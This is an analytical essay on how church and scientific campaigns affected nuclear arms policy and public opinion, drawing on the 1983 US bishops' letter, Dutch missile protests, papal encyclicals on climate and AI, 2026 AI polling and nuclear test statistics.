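The White House took the draft seriously. The Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*, a folder of a National Security Council official's papers, contains a reply that the staff drafted that July for the national security adviser, William Clark, to send to Clare Boothe Luce, a prominent Catholic. The folder's title, which refers to covert Soviet influence, suggests that some officials were suspicious of the bishops, but in the reply the staff treated them as possible allies. The staff complained that the bishops had ignored Reagan's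 arms proposals and misunderstood American strategy, but found their position "remarkably consistent" with existing policy except on first use. They added that the bishops' support would be "enormously helpful" in showing the world that the United States was serious about arms control.

Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, also wrote to the committee. Crisis Magazine's *The Phenomenon of Rhetoric* quotes his letter of September 1982, in which he agreed that arms control must go beyond the status quo and cited Reagan's proposals as proof that it would.

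Bernardin's committee was not persuaded. Its second draft, which appeared shortly before the November elections, called for a "halt" to the testing, production and deployment of new strategic weapons. Dissent's *The Bishops Stay the Course* says that voters in eight of the nine states with a nuclear freeze on the ballot then "followed" the bishops' advice. The timing doesn't show that the bishops changed those votes, since the freeze campaign was already large.

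Clark answered with an open letter as the bishops met that month. Time reported that the administration feared the bishops' criticism would strengthen peace movements at home and abroad, build pressure for one-sided disarmament, and so weaken American negotiators. A group of Catholic members of Congress told Bernardin, in Crisis Magazine's *Dear Archbishop Bernadin*, that laymen were responsible for applying moral principles to defence policy. The bishops voted, with only four against, to finish their own letter at a special meeting the following May.

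Before that they had to consult Rome. On 18 and 19 January 1983 an American delegation met Vatican officials and European bishops, some of whose countries relied on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first if a Soviet invasion succeeded. The Press' *Catholic bishops end their N-summit* (1983) placed the English and Scottish bishops closest to the Americans. *After Tension, Detente* (1984) recalls that French and Dutch bishops had seemed certain not to condemn NATO's strategy. German critics, in Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops*, objected that giving up first use was an old Soviet demand, intended to make West Germany doubt American protection and so make it easier to pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bishops end Vatican talks on A-arms pastoral letter* reported that Bernardin said afterwards that the bishops agreed on principles but differed over how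 to apply them.

Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms* reports that John Paul II, among other recommendations, asked the committee to separate official church teaching, which is authoritative, from practical applications, which are not. The final letter repeatedly makes this distinction. The ban on killing civilians binds Catholics, but the bishops' views on first use deserve only "serious attention and consideration". The bishops still urged NATO to give up first use quickly, but accepted that it would need time to build stronger conventional forces. The consultation in Rome probably weakened the letter more than anything the White House did, because it left Catholic officials free to disagree with the most specific demands.

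The third draft of the letter, released in April 1983, asked for a "curb" on new weapons instead of a "halt". Bernardin said the committee had made the letter more "flexible" to suit some conservative clergy and the administration (Education Week, 1983). A halt sounded like the freeze that Reagan opposed, but a government could claim to be curbing its weapons while continuing to build them.

The bishops, meeting in Chicago, restored the word "halt" and approved the letter by 238 votes to 9 on 3 May. They added a note saying they had chosen their own wording to avoid endorsing any one political initiative. One opponent, Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans, a former paratroop chaplain, said that such arguments would have let the Nazis win the Second World War. But the administration won two additions, which recognised its interest in arms control and its opposition to targeting civilians.

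### What officials changed

The bishops noted that a government can change its declaratory policy (what it says publicly about its nuclear strategy) while its action policy (how it actually plans to use the weapons) stays much the same. They cited American policy since 1945 as an example. The distinction also helps in judging the bishops' own influence.

The bishops got officials to state a clear rule on targeting and defend it in public, but there is no sign that they got anyone to remove a target. In January 1983 Clark wrote to Bernardin that the United States "does not target the Soviet civilian population as such", and in February Weinberger told Congress that under no circumstances would the United States use nuclear weapons deliberately to destroy populations. Clark's staff had already used almost the same words in their draft of July 1982, and had presented them as existing policy.

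The rule still allowed a government to destroy Moscow, as long as it aimed at military targets and not at Muscovites "as such". The bishops' advisers told them that American plans identified 60 military targets in Moscow and 40,000 in the whole Soviet Union. Officials admitted to the committee that a substantial exchange, even one limited to military targets, might kill almost as many people as deliberate attacks on cities.

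Under the rule of discrimination, accurate weapons aimed at missile silos are better than weapons that destroy cities. But, like missile defences, they weaken the other side's ability to retaliate and so encourage it to build more missiles or fire early. The administration appealed to discrimination, arguing that opposing more sophisticated weapons, including the new MX missile, would make it harder to keep a nuclear war limited. The bishops stressed the danger to stability. They opposed missiles that were both vulnerable to attack and able to destroy silos, and noted that several experts put the MX in this group. A moral rule against killing civilians can thus encourage an arms race if campaigners don't combine it with a rule about stability.

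The results in Congress were mixed. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) lists the House's passage of a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 on 4 May, the day after the bishops' vote. The bishops' final letter came too late to explain the vote, but individual bishops had helped earlier. In March 1982 someone wrote to James Hickey, the archbishop of Washington, asking him to endorse the resolution publicly and to get his endorsement to Senator Edward Kennedy's office by the Monday before Kennedy introduced it. Hickey agreed. He then held a three-day seminar with speakers including a serving arms control ambassador, a former CIA director and Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists. The Reagan Library's *American Bishops on Nuclear Policy, 1982-1983 (3)* (2021) includes Hickey's statements, which National Security Council staff had kept. Both campaigners and officials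 evidently thought an archbishop's support mattered.

The freeze resolution was weak by the time it passed. Reagan's supporters had amended it, by 221 votes to 203, so that the freeze would end if negotiators failed to agree on reductions within a set time (Papers Past, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). Even so, Reagan said the day after it passed that he could not responsibly support it, because an immediate freeze would prevent the United States from restoring the balance of arms (Reagan Library, 1983).

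Three weeks after the bishops' vote, the House approved money to buy the MX and develop a way of basing it, by 239 votes to 186 (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*, 1983). The bishops lost the closest thing to a direct test of their letter, a vote on an actual weapon of the kind they opposed.

| What the bishops wanted | What followed |
|---|---|
| No deliberate attacks on civilians | Officials said publicly that this was already policy |
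| No first use of nuclear weapons | NATO kept the option |
| No vulnerable missiles that could destroy silos | The House approved funds for the MX |
| A halt to new weapons on both sides | The House passed a weakened resolution, which Reagan opposed |
| A complete test ban | The United States continued testing until 1992 |
| Deep cuts on both sides | A treaty in 1987 eliminated medium-range missiles |

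The bishops can't claim much credit for the cuts, because Reagan's "zero option" dates from 1981, before they had a draft.

The bishops might have changed nuclear forces more directly by persuading Catholics to refuse nuclear duties. They wrote in their letter that no Christian could rightfully carry out orders aimed at killing civilians. Army leaders who were briefed on the letter worried most about whether Catholic soldiers would obey nuclear orders. But the bishops also called military service a contribution to peace and did not ask Catholics to leave their posts.

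Apart from any effect on Catholic opinion, the letter seems to have most clearly influenced how Americans argued about war. *The Catholic Church and American Foreign Policy* (2002), a Carnegie Council report on a workshop held that year, records that participants considered the letter one of the American church's most influential statements on foreign policy. One participant, the political scientist Bruce Russett, who had helped draft the letter, thought the bishops had written nothing as influential since. Officials used just war criteria to defend the 1991 war against Iraq, although the report does not attribute this to the bishops.

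### The Catholic case for deterrence

Many of the letter's opponents were Catholics who accepted the same just war rules. The best known, the lay theologian Michael Novak, led the writing of a rival letter. His group sent drafts to more than 200 people for comment, and copies went to Bernardin's committee and the Vatican, according to Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Catholic Clergy and Laity*.

Novak argued that the bishops had misdescribed the intention behind deterrence. A government that deters intends above all that nobody should use the weapons, and it succeeds every day that nobody does. It must also be ready to use them, but he thought this readiness should be judged morally by the main purpose it served. Just war teaching imposes a duty to protect the innocent as well as a duty not to kill them. A government that gave up its deterrent might avoid doing wrong itself but leave its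 citizens open to conquest or nuclear blackmail.

This is a serious reply to anyone who rejects deterrence outright. It is less effective against the bishops, who also accepted a right of defence and did not ask for unilateral disarmament. *Viewpoint*, a piece by a Catholic military critic in Air & Space Forces Magazine, overlooked this when it said the second draft put the bishops in the lead of the movement for unilateral disarmament. Novak's argument also relies on deterrence continuing to work. If deterrence fails once, the government must carry out the threat or abandon it, and the good intention that justified the threat does not help it decide which to do.

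Other critics doubted the bishops' alternative to deterrence. In a 1983 critique republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), the strategist Colin Gray said the bishops had not explained why arms control would achieve what it had failed to achieve before. He thought anyone who proposed abandoning a dangerous but working system had to show how to do so safely. George Weigel, a Catholic writer, has since argued in the Denver Catholic that the collapse of Soviet communism resolved the danger, and that Reagan had understood Soviet communism better than many churchmen had.

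Events support each side in part. The Soviet collapse, which few people expected in 1983, did far more than the letter to reduce the danger. According to Crisis Magazine's *Ten Years After the Bishops Again on War and Peace*, David Hollenbach, a theologian who had defended the letter, called it "already dated" in 1989. But Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated the 1987 missile treaty while the Soviet Union still existed, so arms control was not as hopeless as Gray supposed.

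### The Dutch cruise missiles

Churches had more effect on actual weapons in the Netherlands. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American medium-range missiles in five European countries while seeking a deal with Moscow to limit such weapons. The Dutch share was 48 cruise missiles, about 8 percent.

When NATO chose its new missiles, the Dutch Interchurch Peace Council already had a message and a network of parishes with which to oppose them. Protestant and Catholic churches had founded the council in 1966 and given it an official mandate, which included running an annual Peace Week (Interchurch Peace Council, 1972). Its leaders began planning a campaign against nuclear weapons in 1976, according to a Wilson Center account based on the memoir of one of them, Mient Jan Faber. They launched it the next year with the slogan "Help rid the world of nuclear weapons, beginning with the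 Netherlands". The council's *Concept Peace Week and Peace Paper 1977* (1978) proposed that the country remove the nuclear weapons on its soil without waiting for others, a bolder demand than the American bishops ever made.

The Dutch government repeatedly put off deciding whether to host new NATO missiles. In 1979 it accepted that NATO had to respond to new Soviet missiles, but gave itself two years to decide. In December 1981 it postponed again because negotiations had only just begun, according to the Wilson Center. Some 550,000 people protested in The Hague in 1983, according to *Kruisraketten Ongewenst*, a student thesis. An American government summary from that August, released by the Reagan Library (2024), found that only very small proportions of Europeans were active against the missiles, but that the Dutch were the most active.

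In June 1984 the Dutch prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, offered Moscow a bargain. The Netherlands would take its missiles in 1988, two years later than NATO had planned, and only if there was still no arms agreement or the Soviet Union deployed even one more SS-20 missile (The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*, 1984). *Cruise Missiles and the Western Party System* (1986) describes this as a plan to deploy the missiles eventually and weaken the peace movement in the meantime.

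The bargain was a small test of whether restraint by one country would lead its rival to hold back, and the Soviet Union did not hold back. It had 378 SS-20s in June 1984 and, by NATO's estimate, 441 in the autumn of 1985. That October, campaigners handed Lubbers 3.7 million signatures, a number equal to a quarter of the Dutch population, according to *American Cruise Missiles Divide Europe* (2021) on the popular history site Never Was. His government approved deployment anyway in November, making the Netherlands the last of the five countries to agree (Los Angeles Times, *Dutch Approve Missile Deployment Plan*).

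The protests did win something more permanent. At about the same time, the cabinet ended the nuclear role of two squadrons of F-16 fighters and 13 Orion patrol aircraft, despite a personal appeal from NATO's secretary-general. Michael Heseltine, the British defence secretary, called this "profoundly disturbing", and diplomats said he suggested that the Dutch had given in to anti-nuclear protesters. The Dutch defence minister, Jacob de Ruiter, replied that parliament might not have approved the cruise missiles otherwise. Papers Past's *Netherlands criticised over nuclear reduction* reports the exchange. De Ruiter had a motive to blame parliament when facing angry allies, but his explanation fits the years of delay.

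The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 ended the planned deployment before any missiles reached the Netherlands. Without the Dutch delay, 48 missiles would probably have arrived in 1986, and the treaty would then have removed them along with the others, so the delay made a difference of a few years at most. It did not stop the wider deployment, because the four other host countries had accepted their missiles.

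It is harder to say how much of the delay was due to the churches. Secular parties and peace groups also opposed the missiles. Jim and Nancy Forest's *Hollanditis* (2019) calls the council the main source of the Dutch movement, but Jim Forest was a peace activist. West Germany also had enormous protests, yet it deployed on schedule. One difference may have been the Dutch governing party, the Christian Democrats, formed by a merger of Catholic and Protestant parties. Its politicians depended on people who went to the same churches as the campaigners, and the government could not count on the support of all its own members of parliament. The council's advantage was probably that it could divide the governing party as well as draw large crowds.

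### The 2017 treaty and the investors

Unlike the American bishops and the Dutch council, the Holy See can join treaties. It took part in the negotiations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and voted for the text in July 2017. It signed and ratified the treaty on 20 September, the day it opened for signature. The treaty forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons or threaten to use them, so it turns the moral case against deterrence into law for them.

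No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. All nine stayed away from the negotiations, as did every NATO member except the Netherlands. The Dutch parliament had pressed its government to attend after a petition campaign by PAX, the successor to the Interchurch Peace Council. The campaign did not change the government's policy, and the Dutch delegation cast the only vote against the treaty.

Onderco attributes the treaty largely to civil society groups and a few supportive governments, which wanted to stigmatise the possession of nuclear weapons. He notes that most of its supporters belong to regions that had already renounced these weapons. The Holy See had none to give up either. It was a respected supporter of the campaign, but dozens of governments wanted the treaty for their own reasons, and it would very likely have passed without the Vatican's vote. So far the nuclear-armed governments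 have shown little sign of feeling stigmatised.

Campaigners have also tried to influence the companies that build the weapons. PAX's *Don't Bank on the Bomb* reports named these companies and the banks, insurers and pension funds that financed them. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons. The treaty may have encouraged this, but it was not necessary for such decisions. Norway's state pension fund had excluded several such companies in 2006, eleven years before the treaty existed.

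A change of owners is also much easier to observe than a change in production. When a pension fund sells its shares, somebody else buys them. The company's costs rise only if so many investors refuse to hold the shares that the rest demand a higher return. Companies that make warheads, missiles and submarines sell to governments, which can cover the extra cost from taxes. Divestment should have more effect on a company that needs private investors to fund its growth and relies on private customers.

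## Whether religious and scientific appeals move public opinion

Elected governments and companies that sell to the public have reason to care what the public thinks of them. Churches and scientists can use that concern only if their appeals change people's minds. Researchers have tested whether their appeals do this on nuclear arms and climate change, and pollsters have begun to collect relevant figures on artificial intelligence.

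To show that an appeal changed opinion, a researcher has to know what people thought beforehand and how much opinion changed over the same period among people the appeal was unlikely to reach. Suppose opposition to military spending rises by eight points among Catholics after a bishops' letter and by six points among Protestants. The letter then probably accounts for about two of the eight points, and other news for the rest.

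### Catholics and military spending after 1983

Three years after the American bishops published their letter on nuclear deterrence, an official of their conference reported that nobody had yet surveyed its effect. Wald (1992), in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, later used the General Social Survey, in which a new national sample was asked almost every year about spending on "the military, armaments and defense".

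Wald found that Catholics turned sharply against military spending between 1983 and 1984. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist who had earlier analyzed the same survey, put the increase in opposition at 20 percent, and Wald's figures differ only slightly. Catholic opinion on other kinds of public spending stayed much the same, so Catholics had not simply become more liberal. Those with strong ties to the church responded best to the bishops' letter. In earlier decades, more religious Catholics had tended to be more nationalistic, so the bishops seem to have persuaded people who might have been expected to resist.

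The size of the jump is uncertain because the survey tested different wordings in 1984. About a third of the sample heard the old question, another third heard "national defense", and the rest heard "strengthening national defense". Greeley used only the old wording. Wald also included the second group, whose answers matched the first group's, but excluded the third, whose answers differed. Henry Kenski and William Lockwood found a significant difference between Catholics and Protestants only with the old wording, and concluded that the two groups did not really disagree about defence. Wald thought the old question was better because it was more specific. He may be right, since "armaments" is closer to what the bishops wrote about, but the effect is fragile because it depends on one word.

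The sample of Catholics was also small. The survey interviewed about 1,500 people in 1984, and if a quarter of them were Catholic, only about 125 Catholics answered the old question. A percentage from a group that size has a margin of error of about nine points.

The effect soon faded. In a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were 5 percent more inclined than Protestants to think the United States spent too much on defence, about the same gap as before the letter. A brief change of opinion can still matter if it coincides with an important vote, but the House approved the MX missile while the letter was still recent news.

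One reason for the weak effect is that most Catholics never heard of the letter. Four years after it appeared, fewer than a third said they were familiar with it. In the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10 percent of parishioners learned of it from the pulpit. In a 1989 national survey, 28 percent of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70 percent had heard clergy speak about abortion, homelessness or sexual behaviour. The bishops' national office handed out information but gave parishes no programme for discussing it. The Dutch Interchurch Peace Council, by contrast, ran a Peace Week every year.

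Even Catholics who knew the letter may not have deferred to the bishops who wrote it. Wald cites an experiment Bruce McKeown and James Carlson published in 1987, and a 1985 study by Joseph Tamney and Stephen Johnson, as evidence that knowing the message came from the bishops made people neither more nor less likely to accept it. If so, the letter persuaded people by its arguments and not by the bishops' authority. But an experiment that supplies the message can't measure the bishops' ability to get it into the newspapers, where their standing may have helped most.

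### The pope and the climate

Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*, gave researchers a better test, because several had collected opinions before it appeared on 18 June 2015. *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?* (Schonfeld and Winter-Levy, 2020) used a panel survey, which questioned the same Americans in March and again in October. An apparent change therefore could not come from interviewing different people, as it could in Wald's data. Nearly 900 people answered the relevant questions both times.

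The survey asked how much more or less Congress, the president, companies and citizens should do about global warming, on a five-point scale. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy report an effect of 0.27 points for Catholics who attended church at least weekly, significant at the 5 percent level, but this is not the amount by which those Catholics' answers changed. The next table uses the same results to compare each group's change with that of non-Catholics who did not attend weekly, after adjusting for age, education, gender, ethnicity and party.

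| Group | Relative change in support for action |
|---|---|
| Catholics who did not attend weekly | −0.108 |
| Non-Catholics who attended weekly | −0.075 |
| Catholics who attended weekly | +0.087 |

Weekly churchgoers moved 0.195 points further towards action than other Catholics among Catholics, but 0.075 points less than other non-Catholics among non-Catholics. The reported effect is the gap between these two differences, so more than a quarter of it comes from the difference among non-Catholics. If the encyclical also influenced people who weren't churchgoing Catholics, which Schonfeld and Winter-Levy think likely, the comparison understates its effect. But churchgoing Catholics moved less than a tenth of a point further than people with no obvious tie to the pope.

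The other results are weaker. Churchgoing Catholics became more likely to call global warming a religious issue, with a p-value of 0.067. If the encyclical had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this large about seven times in a hundred, and researchers usually want fewer than five. Certainty that the planet was warming did not rise significantly among churchgoing Catholics as a whole. It rose among those who had been sceptical in March, but that analysis covered only 181 sceptics of all faiths, and the p-value was 0.079. Francis also visited the United States in September, so the October answers reflect the visit as well as the encyclical.

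Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also used a survey that happened to be in progress in five European countries when the encyclical came out. In the fifteen days afterwards, Catholics identified more with caring for the environment, by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. This result is also not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Pope Francis made a factual argument, that scientists agree the climate is warming, and a moral one, that Christians have a duty to respond. In the study, churchgoing Catholics who became more certain of the warming also became more supportive of action. Coming to see it as a religious issue made little difference. If this is right, a church that wants to change policy may do more good by passing on what experts have found than by preaching about duty.

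There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. The survey measured certainty on a nine-point scale but offered only three answers on whether warming was a religious issue, and a cruder measure tends to make a real relationship look weaker. Someone can also accept a moral duty without thinking of it as religious. The pattern was almost the same in the whole sample as among churchgoing Catholics, so it may reflect how people generally think about climate change rather than how popes persuade them. Someone who came to favour action for another reason may also then report more certainty about the science.

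*The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict*, by Jacobs, describes an experiment in which people who briefly saw a photograph of the pope became more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. This gives some support to moral appeals, because it suggests that the pope can change how people classify a problem. But regarding climate change as a moral issue is still far from supporting a tax or a treaty.

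### Evidence of no effect, or of backlash

Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, however, found no broad effect of the encyclical on concern about climate change, and Catholics were no more influenced than anyone else. The study analysed 2,755 telephone interviews, about half from the week before the encyclical's publication and half from the two weeks after.

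The study did find that people who had heard of the encyclical were more divided. Liberals who knew of it were more concerned about the climate than liberals who did not, while conservatives who knew of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics faced a conflict between their church and their political allies. Those who had heard of the encyclical rated the pope as less credible on climate change, which let them keep their opinions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which ran the surveys, says in its summary of the study, *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*, that the appeal "backfired" with conservatives.

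The evidence does not firmly show that Pope Francis's encyclical polarised opinion on climate change. People with firm views on the subject follow news about it, so they were more likely to hear of the encyclical. Li and colleagues checked for this using 602 people they had interviewed both before and after publication. The 175 who learned of the encyclical in between did not become significantly more polarised about the climate, although conservatives did again lower their opinion of the pope's credibility. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result suggests that the encyclical somewhat lowered Francis's standing with conservatives without making them more hostile to climate policy.

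Timing may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Li and colleagues finished interviewing on 2 July, when conservative commentators were still attacking the encyclical. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy's second survey came three months later, after the papal visit. *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change* (Landrum and Vasquez, 2020) reviewed the available studies and concluded that Americans had responded along political lines. It also found small and possibly temporary rises in concern about the climate and in the share of people who saw it as a moral issue. An earlier Annenberg Public Policy Center study, led by Asheley Landrum, found no direct effect on beliefs about the climate, but it did find an indirect one, mostly among liberals, through a rise in the pope's credibility.

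Like the bishops' 1983 letter, the encyclical reached few Catholics through the church. A survey cited by Li and colleagues found that 40 percent of American Catholics had heard of it by mid-July, and only 23 percent of those had heard about it at Mass. That is about 9 percent of American Catholics, almost the same as the share in Richmond who heard of the bishops' letter from the pulpit. Parish priests decide whether to mention such texts at Mass.

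Scientists have done no better on climate change, at least over a few months. YouGov's *Pope's encyclical on climate change may have changed some minds* (2015) found that the encyclical moved opinion about as much as a report on rising temperatures from that January by two American science agencies, NASA and NOAA. The effect of the agencies' report soon disappeared. But scientists may have an advantage with audiences who distrust the pope's politics. Li and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which messages that drew on NASA's credibility persuaded even conservatives to reject a misleading claim about the recovery of Arctic ice.

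### Opinion on AI before and after the encyclical

Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on artificial intelligence, in May 2026. In an Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,604 American adults, conducted between 29 May and 1 June, 65 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 1 percent said it was advancing too slowly. This result alone does not show whether the encyclical influenced public opinion.

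Most Americans already thought AI was moving too quickly. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 6 in 10 registered voters polled in the winter said the use of AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found much the same in February. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that opinions of AI were becoming more negative even as more people used it. In October AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, with a figure close to Pew's.

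| Date in 2026 | Pollster | Share saying AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | about 60% |
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov (2026) | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | The Economist/YouGov | 65% |
| October (published) | AP-NORC | 64% |

Americans polled after the encyclical were six points less worried than those polled on 9–11 May, but this is probably due to differences in question wording and chance variation between samples rather than to the encyclical. The rest of the table shows no lasting rise in worry after May, though a small one could be hidden because the pollsters asked different questions of different groups.

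An ordinary national poll would be unlikely to detect an encyclical's effect on Catholics, even if it repeated its questions exactly. The Economist/YouGov poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points. If a fifth of the sample was Catholic, the margin for Catholics alone would be about eight points, and the margin for a change between two such polls would be about eleven. The climate studies give no evidence that an encyclical shifts Catholic opinion by that much.

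The poll also asked about two of Leo's statements. Eighty-three percent agreed that AI does not feel joy or pain or know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Sixty-one percent agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they do not give up their capacity for relationship and love. In *Poll*, a report for the Catholic agency OSV News, Scanlon described this as agreement with the pope. But the pollsters did not tell respondents who had made the statements, and neither statement is a call to slow down.

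YouGov found that people who liked Leo and people who disliked him agreed with the statements at similar rates, and inferred that his ideas about AI are less divisive than other aspects of his papacy. That is a reasonable inference about the ideas, but the poll doesn't show how people would respond if they knew the ideas were his. YouGov could have tested this by naming Leo to a random half of the sample. The 1987 experiment suggests that his name would have made little difference, while the climate studies suggest that it might have put off some conservatives.

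The poll tested a scientific warning in the same way. It presented, without attribution, a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anyone creates a superintelligence, it will kill everyone. Twenty-two percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed. A substantial minority therefore accepts an extreme version of the warning, but the result doesn't show whether researchers persuaded them, or whether more people would agree if they knew that some experts did.

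### Leo's standing with each party

Leo is popular enough for people to listen to him. In The Economist/YouGov poll, 55 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of him and 23 percent an unfavourable one. But he has begun to lose support among Republicans. *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 9,750 adults, including 1,848 Catholics, conducted the same week as the poll.

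| Catholics' view of Leo | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans: favourable | 84% | 72% |
| Republicans: unfavourable | 6% | 22% |
| Democrats: favourable | 89% | 84% |
| Democrats: unfavourable | 2% | 5% |

(Each party includes independents who lean towards it.)

The most likely cause is the public quarrel that began in April between Leo and President Trump over the war with Iran. When YouGov (2026) asked that month whom people agreed with more about the war, 85 percent of Democrats chose the pope and 4 percent chose Trump and Vice President Vance. Smith's report does not cover opinions on AI, so it can't show whether the encyclical gained or lost Leo any support.

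AI does not yet divide Americans as climate change did in 2015. Before *Laudato Si'*, 62 percent of Catholic Democrats but only 24 percent of Catholic Republicans believed humans were warming the climate. In the poll taken after *Magnifica Humanitas*, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. A Republican can therefore accept Leo's criticism of the pace of AI with less risk of disagreeing with other Republicans. But Leo also has fewer people to convert. He could have more effect by making people who already agree care more, though none of these questions about the pace of AI measures how much people care.

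### From opinion to policy

Majorities often don't get the policies they tell pollsters they want, so it matters how much people care. The nuclear freeze of the 1980s, for example, was popular but never became policy. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) found that American policy did tend to follow changes in opinion, especially when the changes were large and lasting and the issue was prominent. The Catholic reaction against military spending may have been large, but it did not last.

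Worry about AI has lasted through 2026, but it is not a high priority for voters. In September, Scanlon (2026) reported in *Washington Letter* that several polls showed concern about AI, with economic issues still ranked first. A politician can quite safely disagree with two-thirds of voters on an issue if few of them will base their vote on it.

Many voters also doubt that the government could do what they want. According to National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, 65 percent of Americans say the government has done "too little" about AI. Yet in the Fox News poll, 63 percent lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has hardly changed since 2023. People who expect regulation to fail have less reason to reward a politician for proposing it.

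AI companies can also point to how much people use their products. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four adults use chatbots every day, while majorities think the technology is advancing too quickly. Someone can consistently use chatbots and hold that view, just as a driver can support lower speed limits, but companies earn money from the use whether or not the user is worried.

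Opposition is more concrete when people can see what they are opposing. In The Economist/YouGov poll, 60 percent of Americans said they would oppose a new data centre in their community and only 24 percent would support one. Of all respondents, 43 percent were strongly opposed. Even among Republicans, 52 percent were against. The suburban protests against missile interceptors in the late 1960s also had a visible target.

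## Whether the nuclear race slowed

Public support, or even a signed treaty, slows an arms race only if governments then test or build less. Outsiders can count nuclear tests fairly accurately and estimate warheads less accurately, so they can check how both changed after the agreements that churches and scientists had promoted.

### Tests before and after 1963

The next table uses *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It leaves out the bombs dropped on Japan and 24 tests that Britain carried out jointly with the United States in Nevada.

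| Period | US, atmospheric | US, underground | Soviet, atmospheric | Soviet, underground | Both countries, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1957 | 110 | 7 | 49 | 0 | 13 |
| 1958–1963 | 105 | 125 | 170 | 2 | 67 |
| 1964–1972 | 0 | 365 | 0 | 157 | 58 |
| 1973–1984 | 0 | 226 | 0 | 280 | 42 |
| 1985–1992 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 57 | 19 |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty ended American and Soviet atmospheric tests. But the two countries had conducted 568 tests by the end of 1963, and they then conducted 1,177 more underground.

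Whether nuclear testing sped up or slowed after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty depends on the years compared. The United States and the Soviet Union together averaged 30 tests a year from 1945 to 1963 and 41 a year from 1964 to 1992. But in the six years before the treaty took effect, they averaged 67, even though neither tested for almost three of those years. They probably rushed some of those tests because they expected a halt, so they might not have kept up that pace even without the treaty.

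The treaty did not visibly slow the American programme, which had already moved largely underground. The United States carried out 43 underground tests in 1963, 45 in 1964 and 56 in 1968, its busiest year under the treaty. The Soviet Union had more to give up because it had tested underground only twice before. After 79 tests in 1962, it never again carried out more than 31 in a year. The treaty may not explain the whole drop, since the Soviet Union had just finished two large series and had not tested in 1963 before it signed.

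Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests, from August 1985 to February 1987, also shows in the figures. The Soviet Union carried out 71 tests in 1982–84 and 33 in 1985–87, so it did not make up for the tests it skipped. The United States carried out 54 in the first period and 45 in the second. The moratorium therefore reduced Soviet testing but drew little or no response from the United States, which it was meant to persuade.

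The totals count several explosions set off together as one test. According to NTI's *global nuclear testing 1945 2006*, they also include 27 American and 116 Soviet "peaceful" explosions, for purposes such as excavation, so the Soviet weapons programme carried out fewer tests than the table shows.

### Less fallout, at little cost to weapon designers

The treaty's clearest physical effect was to reduce fallout. Governments carried out 459 atmospheric tests up to the end of 1963 and 69 afterwards, all 69 by France or China. *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* estimates that atmospheric tests released about 428 megatons in total, at most 32 of them from the later French and Chinese tests. According to the United Nations, an underground test emits negligible fallout by comparison if it is fully contained, but can release a lot if it vents to the surface. The treaty tolerated some leakage as long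 as the debris stayed within the testing country's borders, according to Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty* (2009).

France, which had not signed the treaty, gives a rough idea of what the others might have done without it. France knew how to test underground, having done so 13 times in Algeria between 1961 and 1966. But when it moved its tests to the Pacific in 1966, it returned to testing in the atmosphere and carried out 46 atmospheric tests there by 1974. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States had a large underground site in Nevada and so had less reason to resume atmospheric testing. Still, it suggests that the treaty did more than confirm a change that was happening anyway.

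Weapon designers did lose the chance to test the largest bombs, since the average atmospheric test had a yield of about 810 kilotons and the average underground test about 54. They also could no longer explode a weapon in the air or in space to study its effects there, which was part of Edward Teller's complaint in 1963.

Weapons developers could still do most of their work underground after the 1963 treaty, which mainly restricted large bombs at a time when the superpowers were becoming more interested in small ones. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* attributes the overwhelming majority of tests to developing weapons and studying their effects, and about three-quarters of all tests took place underground. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's tests of the 1990s, all underground, helped it develop a compact warhead.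 China may since have used this design to put several warheads on a type of missile that previously carried one multi-megaton bomb.

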